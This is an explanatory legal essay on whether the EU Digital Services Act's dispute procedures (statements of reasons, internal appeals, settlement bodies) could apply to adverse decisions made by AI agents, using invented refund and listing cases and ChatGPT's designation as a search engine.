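# Could the EU's Dispute Rules for Online Platforms Govern Decisions Made by AI Agents?

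## The platform dispute procedure and the decisions AI agents make

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (DSA, 2022) regulates the duties of online intermediaries, the companies that transmit, store or publish information for other people. It has applied in full since February 2024. Several of its articles cover what happens when such a company acts against a user, for example by deleting a post or closing an account. On most large services, the company must give the user written reasons, and the user can appeal to the company free of charge, take the dispute to an independent body, and still go to court.

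AI agents now make decisions that can harm people as much as platform decisions can. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions using software tools, without a person approving each step. Companies use agents to process refunds, change orders and screen job applications, and people harmed by these decisions often have no comparable way to challenge them. Whether the DSA procedure could fill that gap depends on how each part works and how closely an agent's decision resembles the platform decisions that lawmakers had in mind.

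### The procedure in order

The duties depend on the kind of company. A hosting service, such as a file storage service, stores information that its users provide, at their request. An online platform, such as a social network or an online marketplace, is a hosting service that also disseminates that information to the public.

The procedure begins when a company restricts a user because it concludes that something they supplied is illegal or breaks its terms and conditions. The company may remove the material, make it harder to find, stop payments, or suspend the user's service or account. It may find the material itself or act on a notice, since anyone can report content they believe to be illegal, and software may make the whole decision.

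The company must then give the user a statement of reasons, at the latest when the restriction starts. The statement must identify the restriction (with its duration and territory, where relevant), the facts behind it, any automated means involved, and the law or contract term the company relied on, with an explanation of why the material breaches it. It must also set out how the user can contest the decision. This duty applies to hosting services of every size, except where the company has no electronic contact details for the user or the material is deceptive bulk advertising.

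The later steps apply only to online platforms, and micro and small enterprises are exempt unless they run a very large platform. Users have at least six months after learning of the decision to file an internal appeal electronically and free of charge. If the appeal gives sufficient grounds, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. Either way, it must give a reasoned answer, which must be supervised by qualified staff and not left to software alone. People who reported content that the platform left up can also appeal, so the procedure already covers some decisions not to act.

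A user who still disagrees can turn to a settlement body, an independent organisation that a national regulator has certified to review platform decisions. The user chooses the body and pays nothing or a nominal fee. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. A user who loses owes the platform nothing, unless the body finds that they manifestly acted in bad faith. The body has 90 days to rule, or up to 180 in highly complex disputes. Both sides must take part in good faith, but the ruling is not binding.

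A user can go to court at any stage. The European Commission's guide for users, *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, presents the bodies as a faster and cheaper alternative to a lawsuit. The recitals, the explanatory passages at the front of the DSA, describe a choice between internal appeal, settlement body and court, so users don't have to take these steps in order.

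### Why a private company owes reasons

People are used to asking public authorities to explain and reconsider their decisions. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) identifies the EU's founding treaties and its Charter of Fundamental Rights as the source of EU institutions' duty to give reasons. The Court of Justice treats missing or inadequate reasons as a procedural defect, separate from whether the decision was lawful in substance. An institution can therefore make a defensible decision and still breach this duty because the person affected could not see how the institution reached it.

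The DSA applies this way of thinking to private companies. Besides giving reasons, they must apply their own restrictions diligently, objectively and proportionately, with regard to users' fundamental rights. This is a considerable step, because a private business does not ordinarily have to justify its choice of customers to an outside body. The EU also accepts in the DSA that intermediaries' freedom of contract should in principle be respected. The act leaves them largely free to write their own rules but regulates how they enforce them.

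The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2020), the first draft of the DSA, argues for a new law. Without one, the Commission argued, very large private companies would go on setting and enforcing most of the rules, and their information advantage over users and public authorities would grow. They would also go on blocking lawful speech by mistake. The draft therefore gave users whose information was removed an explanation, a complaint system and access to outside dispute resolution. Some of the 2,863 responses to the public consultation supported the Commission's case, reporting that users saw a mismatch between what companies' policies promised and what the companies did. The Commission based the regulation's legal authority on the internal market, arguing that member states had begun to pass diverging national laws and that a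 single regulation would prevent fragmentation.

This reasoning applies only partly to AI agents. A retailer whose agent refuses a refund also wrote the returns policy, holds the records and enforces the outcome, so the imbalance of knowledge is much the same. But a refund is not speech, few retailers have the reach of a large social network, and a disappointed shopper can often go elsewhere. If free expression is what justifies the DSA procedure, there is little reason to extend it to shops. The DSA's text only partly supports that reading, because Recital 54 bases the duty to give reasons on the negative consequences a restriction may have for the user, and mentions the effect on freedom of expression as one of them.

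The procedure can also be justified on grounds that do not depend on speech. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) starts from the conditions under which people accept decisions made with AI and arrives at nearly the same design: reasons, an impartial review on a fixed timetable, and a remedy. For private companies, it proposes an internal appeal unit separate from the original decision-makers, with an outside ombud, tribunal or regulator above it. This supports having some way to challenge decisions, but it does not settle whether a dispute over a small refund is worth the cost of the full procedure.

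### What counts as an agent

EU law has no ready definition of an AI agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI systems, never uses "agent" as a legal category, because its drafters chose to regulate AI systems whatever their architecture. The paper instead identifies agents by what they do. An agent breaks a goal into sub-tasks and uses outside tools such as databases, web browsers or payment systems. It carries out intermediate steps without asking for approval of each one, and it changes things outside itself, for instance by sending an email or executing a transaction. It then checks the results and adjusts its plan.

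The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar account and adds how the parts fit together. A user states a goal in ordinary language, a general-purpose AI model works out the steps, and surrounding software, known as scaffolding, connects the model to memory, a browser or a computer interface. This connection matters for disputes because it lets the model act. A chatbot that only explains a returns policy can mislead a customer, but the same model can also withhold a refund once it is connected to the order database and the payment system. If an employee examines and approves every step, however, the employee makes the decision and the software only prepares it.

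There is still little evidence on how often agents take consequential actions. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) examined 177,436 tools for agents that developers had put in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. It distinguished tools that read or analyse data from "action tools", which directly modify something outside the agent. Most action tools supported medium-stakes work such as editing files, though some moved money. Software development accounted for 67% of all the tools. The count would miss a retailer's private link between an agent and its own refund system, so it is weak evidence about customer disputes. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) cites a McKinsey survey from mid-2025 in which 62% of respondents at 1,993 companies said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. The survey is old for this technology, and "experimenting" can include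 trials that never involved customers.

### How an adverse action differs from a content removal

An adverse action is an act or refusal by an agent that leaves a person worse off. The European Union wrote the DSA with fully automated restrictions in mind, so automation is not what distinguishes adverse actions from what platforms already do.

When a platform removes content, the dispute concerns a post, video or listing that the user supplied and can usually identify. The platform can check that content against the relevant rule and restore it if the removal was a mistake. An AI agent's refusal to give a refund may instead rest on order records, a warehouse scan and a fraud score, none of which the customer supplied and some of which they have never seen. The refusal also follows a series of steps, so if the agent opened the wrong order at the start, every later step can look reasonable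 and the result will still be wrong. To find the error, a reviewer needs the action trace, which records the agent's instructions, inputs, tool calls and results.

One run of an agent can also cause several harms. It might refuse the money, close the account and email a warning to another company, and an appeal against "the decision" would then have to cover all three. Some of these actions, such as sending the email, cannot be undone in the way a platform restores a post.

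It can also be harder to establish who is responsible for an agent's decision. A platform enforces its own rules on its own service, whereas an agent acts for an operator, the person or organisation that puts it to work. The operator gives the agent a mandate, which is what it is authorised to do and within what limits. An agent can harm someone by following a harsh mandate, which calls for a complaint about the operator's policy, or by overstepping a reasonable one, which calls for a complaint about a failure of control. The operator may have bought the agent from one company, which built it on another company's model. Nannini and colleagues show that the AI Act divides obligations among these parties. The person harmed may know the name of only one of them, or of none.

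### Four situations

What a complaint can achieve depends considerably on who operates the agent and on the affected person's relationship, if any, with that operator. Most cases fall into one of four situations.

In platform moderation, a platform's agent acts against the platform's users. It might read a reported post, look up the author's earlier posts, and then delete the reported post or suspend the account. This case is the closest to what the DSA already describes, except that an agent replaces a simpler filter or a human moderator.

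In an assistant restriction, an AI company limits or closes a user's account, perhaps because an automated check flagged a conversation with its AI assistant as breaking the usage rules. The user may lose stored work as well as the service. The company is enforcing its terms against something the user wrote, as a social network does, but the user wrote it in private.

Business decisions are the broadest group, in which a business's agent decides about a customer, a job applicant or a worker. Nannini and colleagues list customer-service agents that retrieve order histories, process refunds and modify orders, and recruitment agents that screen CVs, rank candidates and draft rejection emails. The business is a party to the deal rather than an intermediary. Questioning such a decision can already be difficult, whether or not an agent made it. *She wanted to know why she was banned from Amazon*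 (Foran, 2026) reported on a regular customer in Mississauga, Ontario, who could no longer place orders over what she called a "technical glitch". She had difficulty getting an explanation and met chatbots when she tried. Canada is outside the DSA's reach, and the ban may not have come from an AI agent.

Harm to third parties, people who have no account or contract with the agent's operator, is the hardest kind to fit into the platform dispute procedure. Suppose a landlord's agent, while checking a prospective tenant, confuses two people with the same name and reports the wrong one to a fraud register. That person has no account through which to appeal and may not learn of the report until a bank turns them down.

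### A refund and a listing

Two invented cases show how much can turn on the operator's line of business.

A retailer sells its own stock online. A customer sends back a winter coat and asks for the €240 she paid. The retailer's AI agent finds four returns in six months in her order history, and a warehouse entry showing that the returned parcel weighed much less than the coat should. It records suspected return fraud, refuses the refund, closes her account and tells her in a two-line message that she has breached the terms of sale. No employee looks at the case before the message goes out. The customer did return the coat, but the warehouse entry gives the weight of somebody else's parcel.

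An online marketplace lets independent sellers offer goods to the public. One seller, a small clothing shop, lists the same kind of coat at the same price. The marketplace's agent reads a courier record that lists a parcel from the shop as far too light to contain a coat, and infers that the shop is charging for coats it does not send. It removes the listing under the marketplace's rule against fraudulent offers. Again, no employee reviews the decision first, and the record belongs to another parcel.

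The agents could run on the same model and make the same mistake from the same sort of data. But the shop has lost information that it supplied and the marketplace displayed to the public. Unless the marketplace is small enough to be exempt, the shop should receive a statement of reasons, and it can appeal and take the dispute to a settlement body. The customer has lost €240 and her account in a dispute over a coat, not over anything she posted. On the ordinary reading of the DSA's coverage tests, the retailer doesn't owe her any of those steps.

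## Which agent decisions the Digital Services Act already covers

The coat customer and the clothing shop end up in different positions because of a few definitions in the DSA. Article 3 defines the services, Article 17 governs the statement of reasons, Article 19 exempts small firms, and Articles 20 and 21 create the internal appeal and the right to go to a settlement body. Put in order, they amount to a test with four questions:

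1. Is the company running a hosting service?
2. Is the service also an online platform, and is the company too big for the small-firm exemption?
3. Is the measure on the statutory list of restrictions on visibility, payments, service and accounts?
4. Did the company take the measure because it judged the user's information to be illegal or in breach of its terms?

A company that meets every condition except being an online platform must still give a statement of reasons, but it does not have to offer an internal appeal or a settlement procedure. If any other condition is not met, none of these three duties applies to the decision.

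None of the questions is about who or what made the decision. The text published by the Council of the European Union (2022) requires a platform to give reasons for a restriction regardless of how it decided to impose it, so a platform that hands its moderation to an agent keeps all its duties.

Whether the Act covers an agent's decision depends partly on who runs the agent. Husovec (2024) concludes in *Fair Moderation Process* that, on services such as Wikipedia where volunteers do much of the moderating, the Act covers the provider's own moderation, but covers the volunteers' only if the provider specifically instructs them. Moderation by an agent that the platform runs is plainly the provider's own. But if a volunteer moderator of a discussion group runs a private agent to delete posts, the people who wrote them probably have no right to reasons or an appeal, even if the platform uses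 the same model elsewhere.

### Storing and publishing

Hosting is a broad category that includes file storage, web hosting and advertising servers, but the company must store the information at the user's request. A coat retailer doesn't qualify, because its business is selling coats and it keeps customers' order histories for its own purposes. Selling through an intermediary doesn't make the retailer one, since Article 2 excludes services that are not intermediary services even when they are provided through an intermediary. If the retailer sells through a large marketplace and its own agent refuses a refund, the DSA doesn't cover that refusal, even though it covers the marketplace.

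Many companies do both kinds of business. Under Recital 15, the rules apply only to the company's services that fall within their scope. Suppose the coat retailer also publishes customer reviews. If its agent deletes the customer's review, the retailer may owe her a statement of reasons, but the procedure still wouldn't cover its earlier refusal to give her the €240.

Whether she could also appeal depends on whether the reviews make the shop an online platform. Under the DSA, a service does not become one by disseminating content to the public if this is only a minor, ancillary feature of another service and cannot technically work without it, as long as the company has not combined the two to escape the rules. Recital 13 gives the comments section of an online newspaper as a possible example, and a shop's review section looks much the same.

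"Public" means available to a potentially unlimited number of people. A group that requires registration still counts if the service admits people automatically, but email and private messaging do not. Husovec puts the size threshold at 50 employees or €10 million in turnover, which includes platforms far smaller than the largest services. He expects the settlement procedure to apply to smaller platforms such as Vinted, Tripadvisor, Discord and GitHub if they meet the threshold.

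### The measure and the reason for it

Husovec treats the list of measures in Article 17 as exhaustive. The list includes removing or demoting a post, withholding earnings, slowing down a user's service and blocking an account. It usually excludes warning labels and general changes to a recommender system. Internal appeals also do not cover a decision to disclose information about a user.

These gaps can cause problems when an agent takes several actions in one run. A marketplace's agent might remove a listing, give the seller a fraud score and send the seller's details to a payment company. The seller could use the procedure to challenge the removal, but not the score or the disclosure, which may do more lasting damage.

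The rest of the Digital Services Act suggests that a refund is not one of the "monetary payments" on the list. Article 17 describes these as payments related to the user's information, Article 20 refers to the user's ability to monetise that information, and Recital 55 gives advertising revenue as the example. A refund is money that a seller owes a buyer. Husovec therefore places consumers' disputes with marketplaces over goods, services and delivery outside the settlement procedure, even though the marketplace is an online platform. Other EU rules provide for separate dispute bodies in such cases. Traders, however, can often take a marketplace to a settlement body if it hides their offers, deducts penalties or suspends their accounts.

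Many more decisions fall outside the Act because of the company's reason for making them. A file storage company's agent might close one account because it found malware among the files and another because the payment card looked stolen. Both customers lose their files, but only the first is entitled to a statement of reasons, because only that closure rests on information the customer had stored.

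The line between information and conduct is less clear than this example suggests. Husovec reads "content" as shorthand for users' content or their behaviour. The DSA's definition of illegal content includes information that is unlawful in relation to an activity, such as a sale. Husovec reads the rules on breaches of a company's terms just as broadly, arguing that lawmakers clearly meant to cover both. Article 20 gives this reading some support, because it requires a platform to reverse its decision if a complaint shows that the user's "conduct does not warrant the measure taken".

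The clothing shop relies on some of this breadth, because the words and pictures in its listing are fine and the marketplace's agent objects only to the suspected contents of the parcel. The removal still passes the test because the marketplace treats the listing as a fraudulent offer, which is information about a sale it believes to be unlawful. If the marketplace had suspended the shop for slow deliveries, the shop would have had to rely on Husovec's reading alone.

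The condition is even harder to apply when an agent combines order records, device data and a fraud score, because the company can describe the same decision as removing a fraudulent listing or as managing a risky customer. If courts read the condition literally, whether the user has any rights could depend on which description the company chooses. That is a good reason to prefer the broader reading, though no reading of "information" helps a customer whose retailer hosts nothing for her.

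### Results for the four situations

The table below applies the test to agents' decisions, assuming that the platforms are too large for the exemption.

| Decision by an agent | Hosting service? | Online platform? | Measure on the list? | Based on the user's information? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social network deletes a post | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Reasons, internal appeal, settlement body |
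| Marketplace removes the shop's coat listing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Reasons, internal appeal, settlement body |
| Storage company closes an account over malware | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Reasons only |
| Storage company closes an account over a suspect card | Yes | No | Yes | No | Nothing |
| AI company closes an account over private prompts | Probably | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Probably reasons only |
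| Retailer refuses the coat refund and closes the account | No | No | Account closure only | No | Nothing |
| Employer rejects a job applicant | No | No | No | No | Nothing |
| Landlord reports the wrong person to a fraud register | No | No | No | No | Nothing |

Most agent decisions outside the platforms probably belong in the lower half. Most of the refunds, order changes and CV screening that Nannini and colleagues describe come from companies that host nothing for the person concerned. Even when a company does host something, its agents may act on late payments or fraud scores that have little to do with what the user stored.

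The employer does store a CV that the job applicant uploaded, but it collects the CV to fill a vacancy, and rejecting an applicant is not on the list in any case. A job platform that removes a person's public profile for breaking its rules is in the same position as the social network.

The person whom the landlord's agent mistook for somebody else can use the Digital Services Act only if the false accusation also appears publicly on an online platform. That person can then report it as illegal and contest the platform's refusal to remove it. This could get the accusation taken down, but it would not oblige the landlord to explain or correct anything.

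### When an assistant refuses or ends a chat

An AI company that closes an account because of what the user typed has taken a measure listed in the DSA, for a reason the DSA covers. Smaller interventions, such as an assistant declining a request, are harder to classify. The user still has a working account and everything stored in it, so they would have to argue that the company had suspended the service "in part".

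A single refusal by an AI model is probably outside the DSA. The argument that it partially suspends the service has some support, since Husovec counts reduced speed and suspended rights as restrictions of a service, but those measures normally last beyond a single request. If every refusal were a partial suspension, an AI company would have to send a notice with reasons each time its model declined a prompt. Husovec warns that reading "visibility restrictions" too broadly could seriously strain the development of platforms, and the same concern applies here. Many refusals also have nothing to do with a breach by the user, because the model may lack the necessary tool or have misunderstood a harmless question.

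If a company ends a chat because the user's messages broke its rules, and prevents the user from continuing it, the company has a weaker case that the Act doesn't apply, since it has withdrawn something because of information the user supplied. The loss may still be too slight to call a suspension if the user can open a new chat at once. Disabling image generation on the account for a month because of earlier prompts would much more clearly be a suspension.

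The size of a user's loss is a poor guide to whether the Act covers a decision. An assistant that abandons a half-finished travel booking may cost its user hundreds of euros, but the company has failed to complete a task without restricting anything the user stored or published.

### ChatGPT's designation as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated OpenAI's ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first AI chatbot to receive that status. It designated Reddit and Roblox as very large online platforms on the same day. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, all three had declared at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, the threshold for designation, and have until January 2027 to meet the additional duties.

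ChatGPT is far above that threshold. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page reports an average of about 185.6 million monthly recipients of ChatGPT search in the EU for the six months to 30 September 2026. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) gives a figure of about 159 million for the six months to March. It also reports that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and classed it as a search engine because it can respond to users' prompts by searching the web, among other means.

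The designation requires risk assessments, measures to reduce the risks, independent audits, data access for researchers, and public reporting. These duties concern the service as a whole, and none requires OpenAI to reconsider a decision to close one person's account. Articles 20 and 21 would require that, but they apply to "providers of online platforms". Lawmakers named search engines alongside platforms in other parts of the DSA, such as the rules on reporting user numbers, so they probably left search engines out of these two articles deliberately.

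A search engine does not become a platform by growing. Husovec notes that very large search engines are not explicitly subject to the settlement procedure, but adds that some of their features may themselves be platforms and considers the question far from resolved.

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that people often use ChatGPT without searching the web, and that the designation decision does not appear to separate its functions. They suggest that the chat function may be a "related system", which OpenAI would have to include when assessing the risks of search. Even if they are right, a wider risk assessment would not give users a right to appeal the closure of their accounts.

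The same assistant could attract different duties if a company built it into another service. Before the designation, Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* quoted a Commission source who said the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, like Grok, the chatbot built into X. Someone who loses an X account over prompts to Grok has a good argument for using the whole procedure, because X is an online platform, while someone who loses a ChatGPT account over the same prompts must first show that ChatGPT is more than a search engine.

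### The case for treating ChatGPT as a hybrid

Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) make the fullest argument that ChatGPT is more than a search engine. In *Between search and platform*, which predates the designation, they contend that ChatGPT combines a search engine with parts of an online platform, and that both are forms of hosting.

Lorente and Gardhouse begin with search engines. The DSA calls a search engine an intermediary service but recognises only three kinds of intermediary: those that transmit information, those that copy it temporarily to speed up transmission, and those that host it. They reason that a search engine must be one of the three, and that hosting fits best because the company stores queries to personalise results. They acknowledge that legal scholars disagree about this. It is also a stretch to say that people who type a query are asking the company to store it. But the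 case for ChatGPT as a hosting service does not depend on this argument, because chats differ from queries in a way that supports that case.

A user supplies each prompt, and ChatGPT keeps the conversation so that the user can continue it later. Lorente and Gardhouse treat this as an implied request for storage. They point out that the DSA requires a "direct request" before information counts as disseminated to the public, but uses no such language for storage.

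Lorente and Gardhouse discuss an objection from Philipp Hacker and colleagues, who argue that a large AI model cannot be a hosting service because the model, not the user, produces the text. Hacker and colleagues also rely on a Court of Justice ruling that a company can lose its status as a host if it gives up its neutral position. Lorente and Gardhouse respond by focusing on prompts rather than the model's output. That is the right focus for disputes over closed accounts, since the company usually objects to what the user typed. The neutrality argument is weaker here than it may seem, because it concerns a host's protection from liability for users' content. Husovec explains that companies must follow the DSA's moderation procedures even after losing that protection.

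A better objection is that implied requests could make almost everything count as hosting. The coat customer also filled in an online returns form, and the retailer stored what she entered. If that were enough, every shop with an online form would have to provide statements of reasons. Lorente and Gardhouse avoid this result by requiring that storage last for some time and be a key functionality of the service. A chat history that the user can reopen meets these requirements much better than a returns form does. They also note that OpenAI keeps prompts to train later models, but this is weaker support for classifying the service as hosting because that storage mainly serves OpenAI.

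OpenAI's conduct fits the view that ChatGPT is at least partly a hosting service. The company offers users a form for reporting illegal content under Article 16, which binds hosting services. The form's page mentions appeals but cites neither Article 20 nor Article 21. If that view is right, OpenAI should give reasons to a user whose account it closes over private prompts. Outsiders would find it difficult to check whether it does, because the public database of statements of reasons only collects them from online platforms, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

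The Act provides an internal appeal and a settlement body only where a service disseminates information to the public, so private prompts do not qualify. Shared chats are a closer case because anyone with the link can open them. But Lorente and Gardhouse conclude that they do not qualify either, because ChatGPT has no public directory or feed where strangers could find them. This seems right, since Recital 14 requires that people can reach the information without further action by the person who provided it, and a reader needs the user to pass on the link. A chatbot that publishes conversations in an open feed would be different, and Lorente and Gardhouse note that Meta has moved in that direction.

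Lorente and Gardhouse conclude that public custom GPTs, their strongest example, meet the definition of an online platform. Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT to which a paying user has added instructions and documents. OpenAI stores this material until the creator deletes it, and the creator can let every registered user find and use the custom GPT.

The main difficulty is the exception for minor features. A custom GPT cannot run without ChatGPT's underlying model, much as a newspaper's comments section depends on the articles. OpenAI could argue that the feature is a minor functionality of a service that people mostly use for other things. But a searchable catalogue of user-made products is more like an app store than a comments section, and its creators may put serious work into what they publish. The catalogue is therefore better seen as an online platform. Whether a court calls it minor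 could still depend on how many people use it, which Lorente and Gardhouse describe as unknown.

Even a complete win on this point would help few users. A creator could appeal if OpenAI removed their public custom GPT, and could probably contest a resulting account closure. But the duties apply to each service separately, so a user who has only held private conversations would gain no right of appeal from someone else's custom GPT.

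### When a platform blocks a user's agent

Agents also act for customers, and some platforms object. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser can shop through a customer's Amazon account. It sued in a US federal court under laws against unauthorised access to computers. Because the case is between two companies under American law, it cannot settle what a platform in Europe owes a customer whose agent it blocks.

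If a marketplace suspends a customer's account because an AI agent used it, it is taking a measure that the DSA lists. It is less clear whether the reason for the suspension qualifies, since the customer broke a rule about how to use the service and posted nothing the marketplace objects to. Under Husovec's broad reading, which includes behaviour, the customer could demand reasons and appeal, but under a literal reading they would have no right to do either.

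A marketplace might instead leave the account open and block only the agent from connecting. The customer could still buy things without the agent, so they would have to argue that losing automated access is a partial suspension. That may well be true for someone whose disability makes ordinary websites hard to use, but it would be harder to argue for most shoppers.

A filter that blocks every agent is even harder to challenge as an individual decision. Husovec discusses a similar problem with rankings, where a change that targets specific items calls for individual explanations but one that targets a whole category calls only for general disclosure. By analogy, a marketplace could announce a ban on agents in its terms without notifying each customer. The case is simpler when an agent has published something. If it lists a customer's old bicycle for sale and the marketplace removes the advert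 under its rules, the customer can use the full procedure, just as if they had written the advert themselves.

### What settlement bodies turn away

People already struggle to tell which disputes the DSA covers, even on social networks. User Rights, a settlement body in Berlin that specialises in social media, declared 4,281 of the 8,749 cases it received inadmissible, according to *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* by Eder, Russo and colleagues, some of whom work for User Rights. About half of those rejections, or roughly a quarter of all cases received, concerned disputes outside Article 21.

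The total probably includes both people who brought a real grievance to the wrong place and people who misunderstood what the body does, but it does not distinguish between them. It does show that a complaint to a specialised body about a familiar kind of service can still fall outside that body's remit. Extending the procedure to only some agents' decisions would add another boundary. Customers would have to work out whether a decision was covered without knowing whether the company hosts anything for them or what its agent relied on.

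Eder and colleagues report that Hungary's settlement body, the Online Platform Vitarendező Tanács, rejected complaints about accounts suspended after hacking because it could identify no distinct decision that the user could challenge under Article 21. Losing an account is one of the harms on the list, but the procedure also requires a decision that the platform made because of information the user provided. When an intruder has taken over the account, it may be unclear whether the platform made such a decision, and any offending posts came from the intruder rather than the user.

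Agents could produce many disputes of this kind. For example, a marketplace's agent might misread a message and change a seller's contact address. If a security system then requires a code sent to the new address, the seller can no longer log in. The seller has lost the account, just as if the marketplace had closed it, but the action trace may contain no decision to suspend anyone and no finding that the seller broke a rule.

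## Statements of reasons for an agent's actions

A statement of reasons would help the clothing shop only if it were detailed enough to show that the agent had relied on a record of somebody else's parcel. The same would be true for the coat customer, if she were entitled to a statement.

### What Article 17(3) requires

The European Union set out the minimum contents of a statement in six points, (a) to (f).

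Point (a) covers the measure and, where relevant, its duration and territory. The marketplace would state that it has removed the shop's listing throughout the EU, with no end date. It could leave out any other action the agent took in the same run that is not a listed measure, such as raising the shop's fraud score.

Under point (b), the company must state the facts and circumstances it relied on, including whether it acted on a notice or on its own initiative. It must identify the person who sent the notice only where strictly necessary. Husovec explains that this depends on whether the user needs the name to mount a defence. A seller who faces a trademark claim has to know who claims to own the mark, but the identity of the person who reported child sexual abuse images is often irrelevant. By the same logic, the company should tell the shop which courier record the agent relied on, because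 otherwise the shop cannot show that the parcel was not its own.

Point (c) covers the use of automated means to find the content and to decide what to do about it. A sentence such as "we made this decision by automated means" would probably be enough, though it would apply equally to a keyword filter and to an agent that searched three databases and took forty steps.

The company must cite either a law (point (d)) or a term of its contract (point (e)), and explain why the user's information breaches it. The marketplace therefore has to connect its facts to its rule. An honest explanation would show that the case against the shop is weak, since a light parcel could also mean a faulty scale or a different order.

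Point (f) is the user's options for redress.

Article 17(4) also requires the information to be as precise and specific as is reasonably possible, and to allow the user to make effective use of those options. This is the shop's best argument for receiving the parcel's tracking number, because a mention of "courier data" alone gives it nothing to check. But the Act does not expressly require companies to identify individual records, so a marketplace could argue that a general description is enough.

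Husovec also notes that Article 17 does not prevent an automated system from issuing the statement, and expects larger platforms to automate the task. An agent could therefore write the statement of reasons for its own actions.

### The public database

Online platforms must remove personal data from the statements they send to the European Commission's public *DSA Transparency Database*. Its home page showed about 3.8 billion statements from 367 active platforms over 180 days in 2026. Platforms had marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated.

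The European Commission's *API and Schema* page specifies the format for statements of reasons. Platforms choose from fixed values for the type of restriction, the category of violation and the degree of automation (full, partial or none). They have up to 5,000 characters to describe the facts and 2,000 to explain why the content breaks the rule. There is no field for the model, its version, the tools it used or the records it consulted, so an agent and a simple filter would look the same unless the platform chose to describe these details in the free text.

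The database leaves out the moderated content and the options for redress. The European Commission explains that the options matter only to the person who receives the statement. The public entries are therefore more useful for studying patterns across many decisions than for checking one of them.

Even patterns in the database can be misleading. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) reports that Facebook and Instagram described extensive fully automated moderation in their transparency reports but recorded none in the database. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) cites an earlier study that found that the social media platforms it examined formally complied but omitted many informative optional details.

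Platforms may choose a catch-all category so often partly because of how the database's categories are designed. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) used language models to compare the categories with platforms' terms and conditions, and found that the categories overlap and partly concern different subjects from the terms. This evidence is tentative, because the automated classification agreed only modestly with a single human annotator's. But if one set of categories fits social networks and marketplaces poorly, it would probably fit decisions about refunds, job applications and tenant checks even worse.

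### What real statements leave out

Brandes tested how much someone who was not involved in a decision could learn from the public statements. Brandes derived ten questions from four things a reader should be able to do with a record: explain the decision, see how far to rely on it, work through it again, and challenge it. The answer to each question had to be necessary for at least one of these uses. Brandes then matched the questions to the 35 fields in the database's format.

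The format can fully answer four of the ten questions: what material the company considered, who decided, which rule applied and how, and what restriction resulted. It can partly answer two. One is what someone alleged about the content, and the other is what the decision does not establish, for which there is only an optional yes-or-no field on whether the content was also illegal. It has no field for the remaining four:

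- why the matter was open to doubt
- what conditions the restriction depends on
- whether someone else could work through the decision again
- how to challenge it

Brandes then examined 25 real statements, each from a different platform. To choose them, Brandes put the platforms in a random order and took the first statement listed for 2 November 2026, except for two from later that month. In 18 statements, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule. Fifteen of those repeated the rule or category, described the process, or named no rule. The other three cited a narrower rule without identifying what in the item had broken it.

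Twenty-four of the 25 statements failed a stricter standard, which accepted only facts about the particular item. The exception concerned a browser extension that a platform removed for requesting two named permissions it did not use. Its developer could check that claim and fix the problem. By contrast, one platform had filled the required field for facts with the French word for "empty".

The study is small and has one author. A language model graded the statements, a second one reviewed the grades, and Brandes checked them, but no independent person repeated the work. Brandes had also already designed a record format and wrote the ten questions with it in mind.

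The study also looked only at public entries, but the user receives a separate notice. That notice must include the options for redress and may contain personal data, so it can be more specific than the public entry. A platform might give a seller an order number and delete it from the public version. The figure of 18 out of 25 is therefore not an estimate of how often platforms breach Article 17.

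The study shows that a compulsory field does not guarantee a useful answer. Brandes's own format had the same weakness, since its automatic check accepted a record in which all 19 fields meant to answer the ten questions were empty. A law that only added more fields for AI agents could produce longer notices that are no easier to contest.

### A statement for the coat customer

The table below shows a draft of the statement that the coat customer would need, with invented details. In the last column, "Article 17" means only that the Act already requires hosting services to provide this kind of information.

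| Field | Draft statement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Measures | On 12 November 2026 we refused your €240 refund, recorded suspected return fraud and closed your account with no end date. | Article 17(3)(a), but the refund and the fraud record would have to join the list of measures |
| Facts | The returned parcel weighed 0.3 kg. The coat weighs 1.8 kg. You returned four orders in six months. | Article 17(3)(b) |
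| Automation | An AI agent took these measures. No employee reviewed them. | Article 17(3)(c) |
| Rule and reasoning | Our terms allow us to refuse a refund if the item does not come back, and to close an account for fraud. We concluded from the weight that the coat was not in the parcel. | Article 17(3)(e) |
| Redress | You can complain free of charge until 12 May 2027. You can also go to court. | Article 17(3)(f), but the retailer would first need a complaints procedure |
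| Mandate | The agent may refuse refunds of up to €300 and close accounts when it finds return fraud. | New |
| Data consulted | Your order, your returns since May, a fraud score of 78 out of 100, and the warehouse entry for the parcel with tracking number ending 207. | New as a separate field, partly covered by Article 17(3)(b) |
| Tool calls | 10:02 opened order and returns history. 10:03 opened warehouse entry and requested fraud score. 10:04 recorded suspected fraud, refused refund, closed account. 10:05 sent message. | New |
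| Versions | Model version 4.1. Returns policy version 12, in force since 1 September. | New |
| What we can reverse | We can pay the refund, reopen the account with its order history and delete the fraud record. We have not shared that record. | New |

The tracking number is the most useful detail for the customer. If her posting receipt shows a different number, she can quickly find the mistake without knowing anything about the model. If she were told only the weight, she could insist that she had sent the coat, but she wouldn't know why the retailer thought otherwise.

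She could dispute the facts. She could also use the mandate to check whether the agent had exceeded its authority, as it would have if its limit had been €200, or whether the retailer's policy was itself too harsh.

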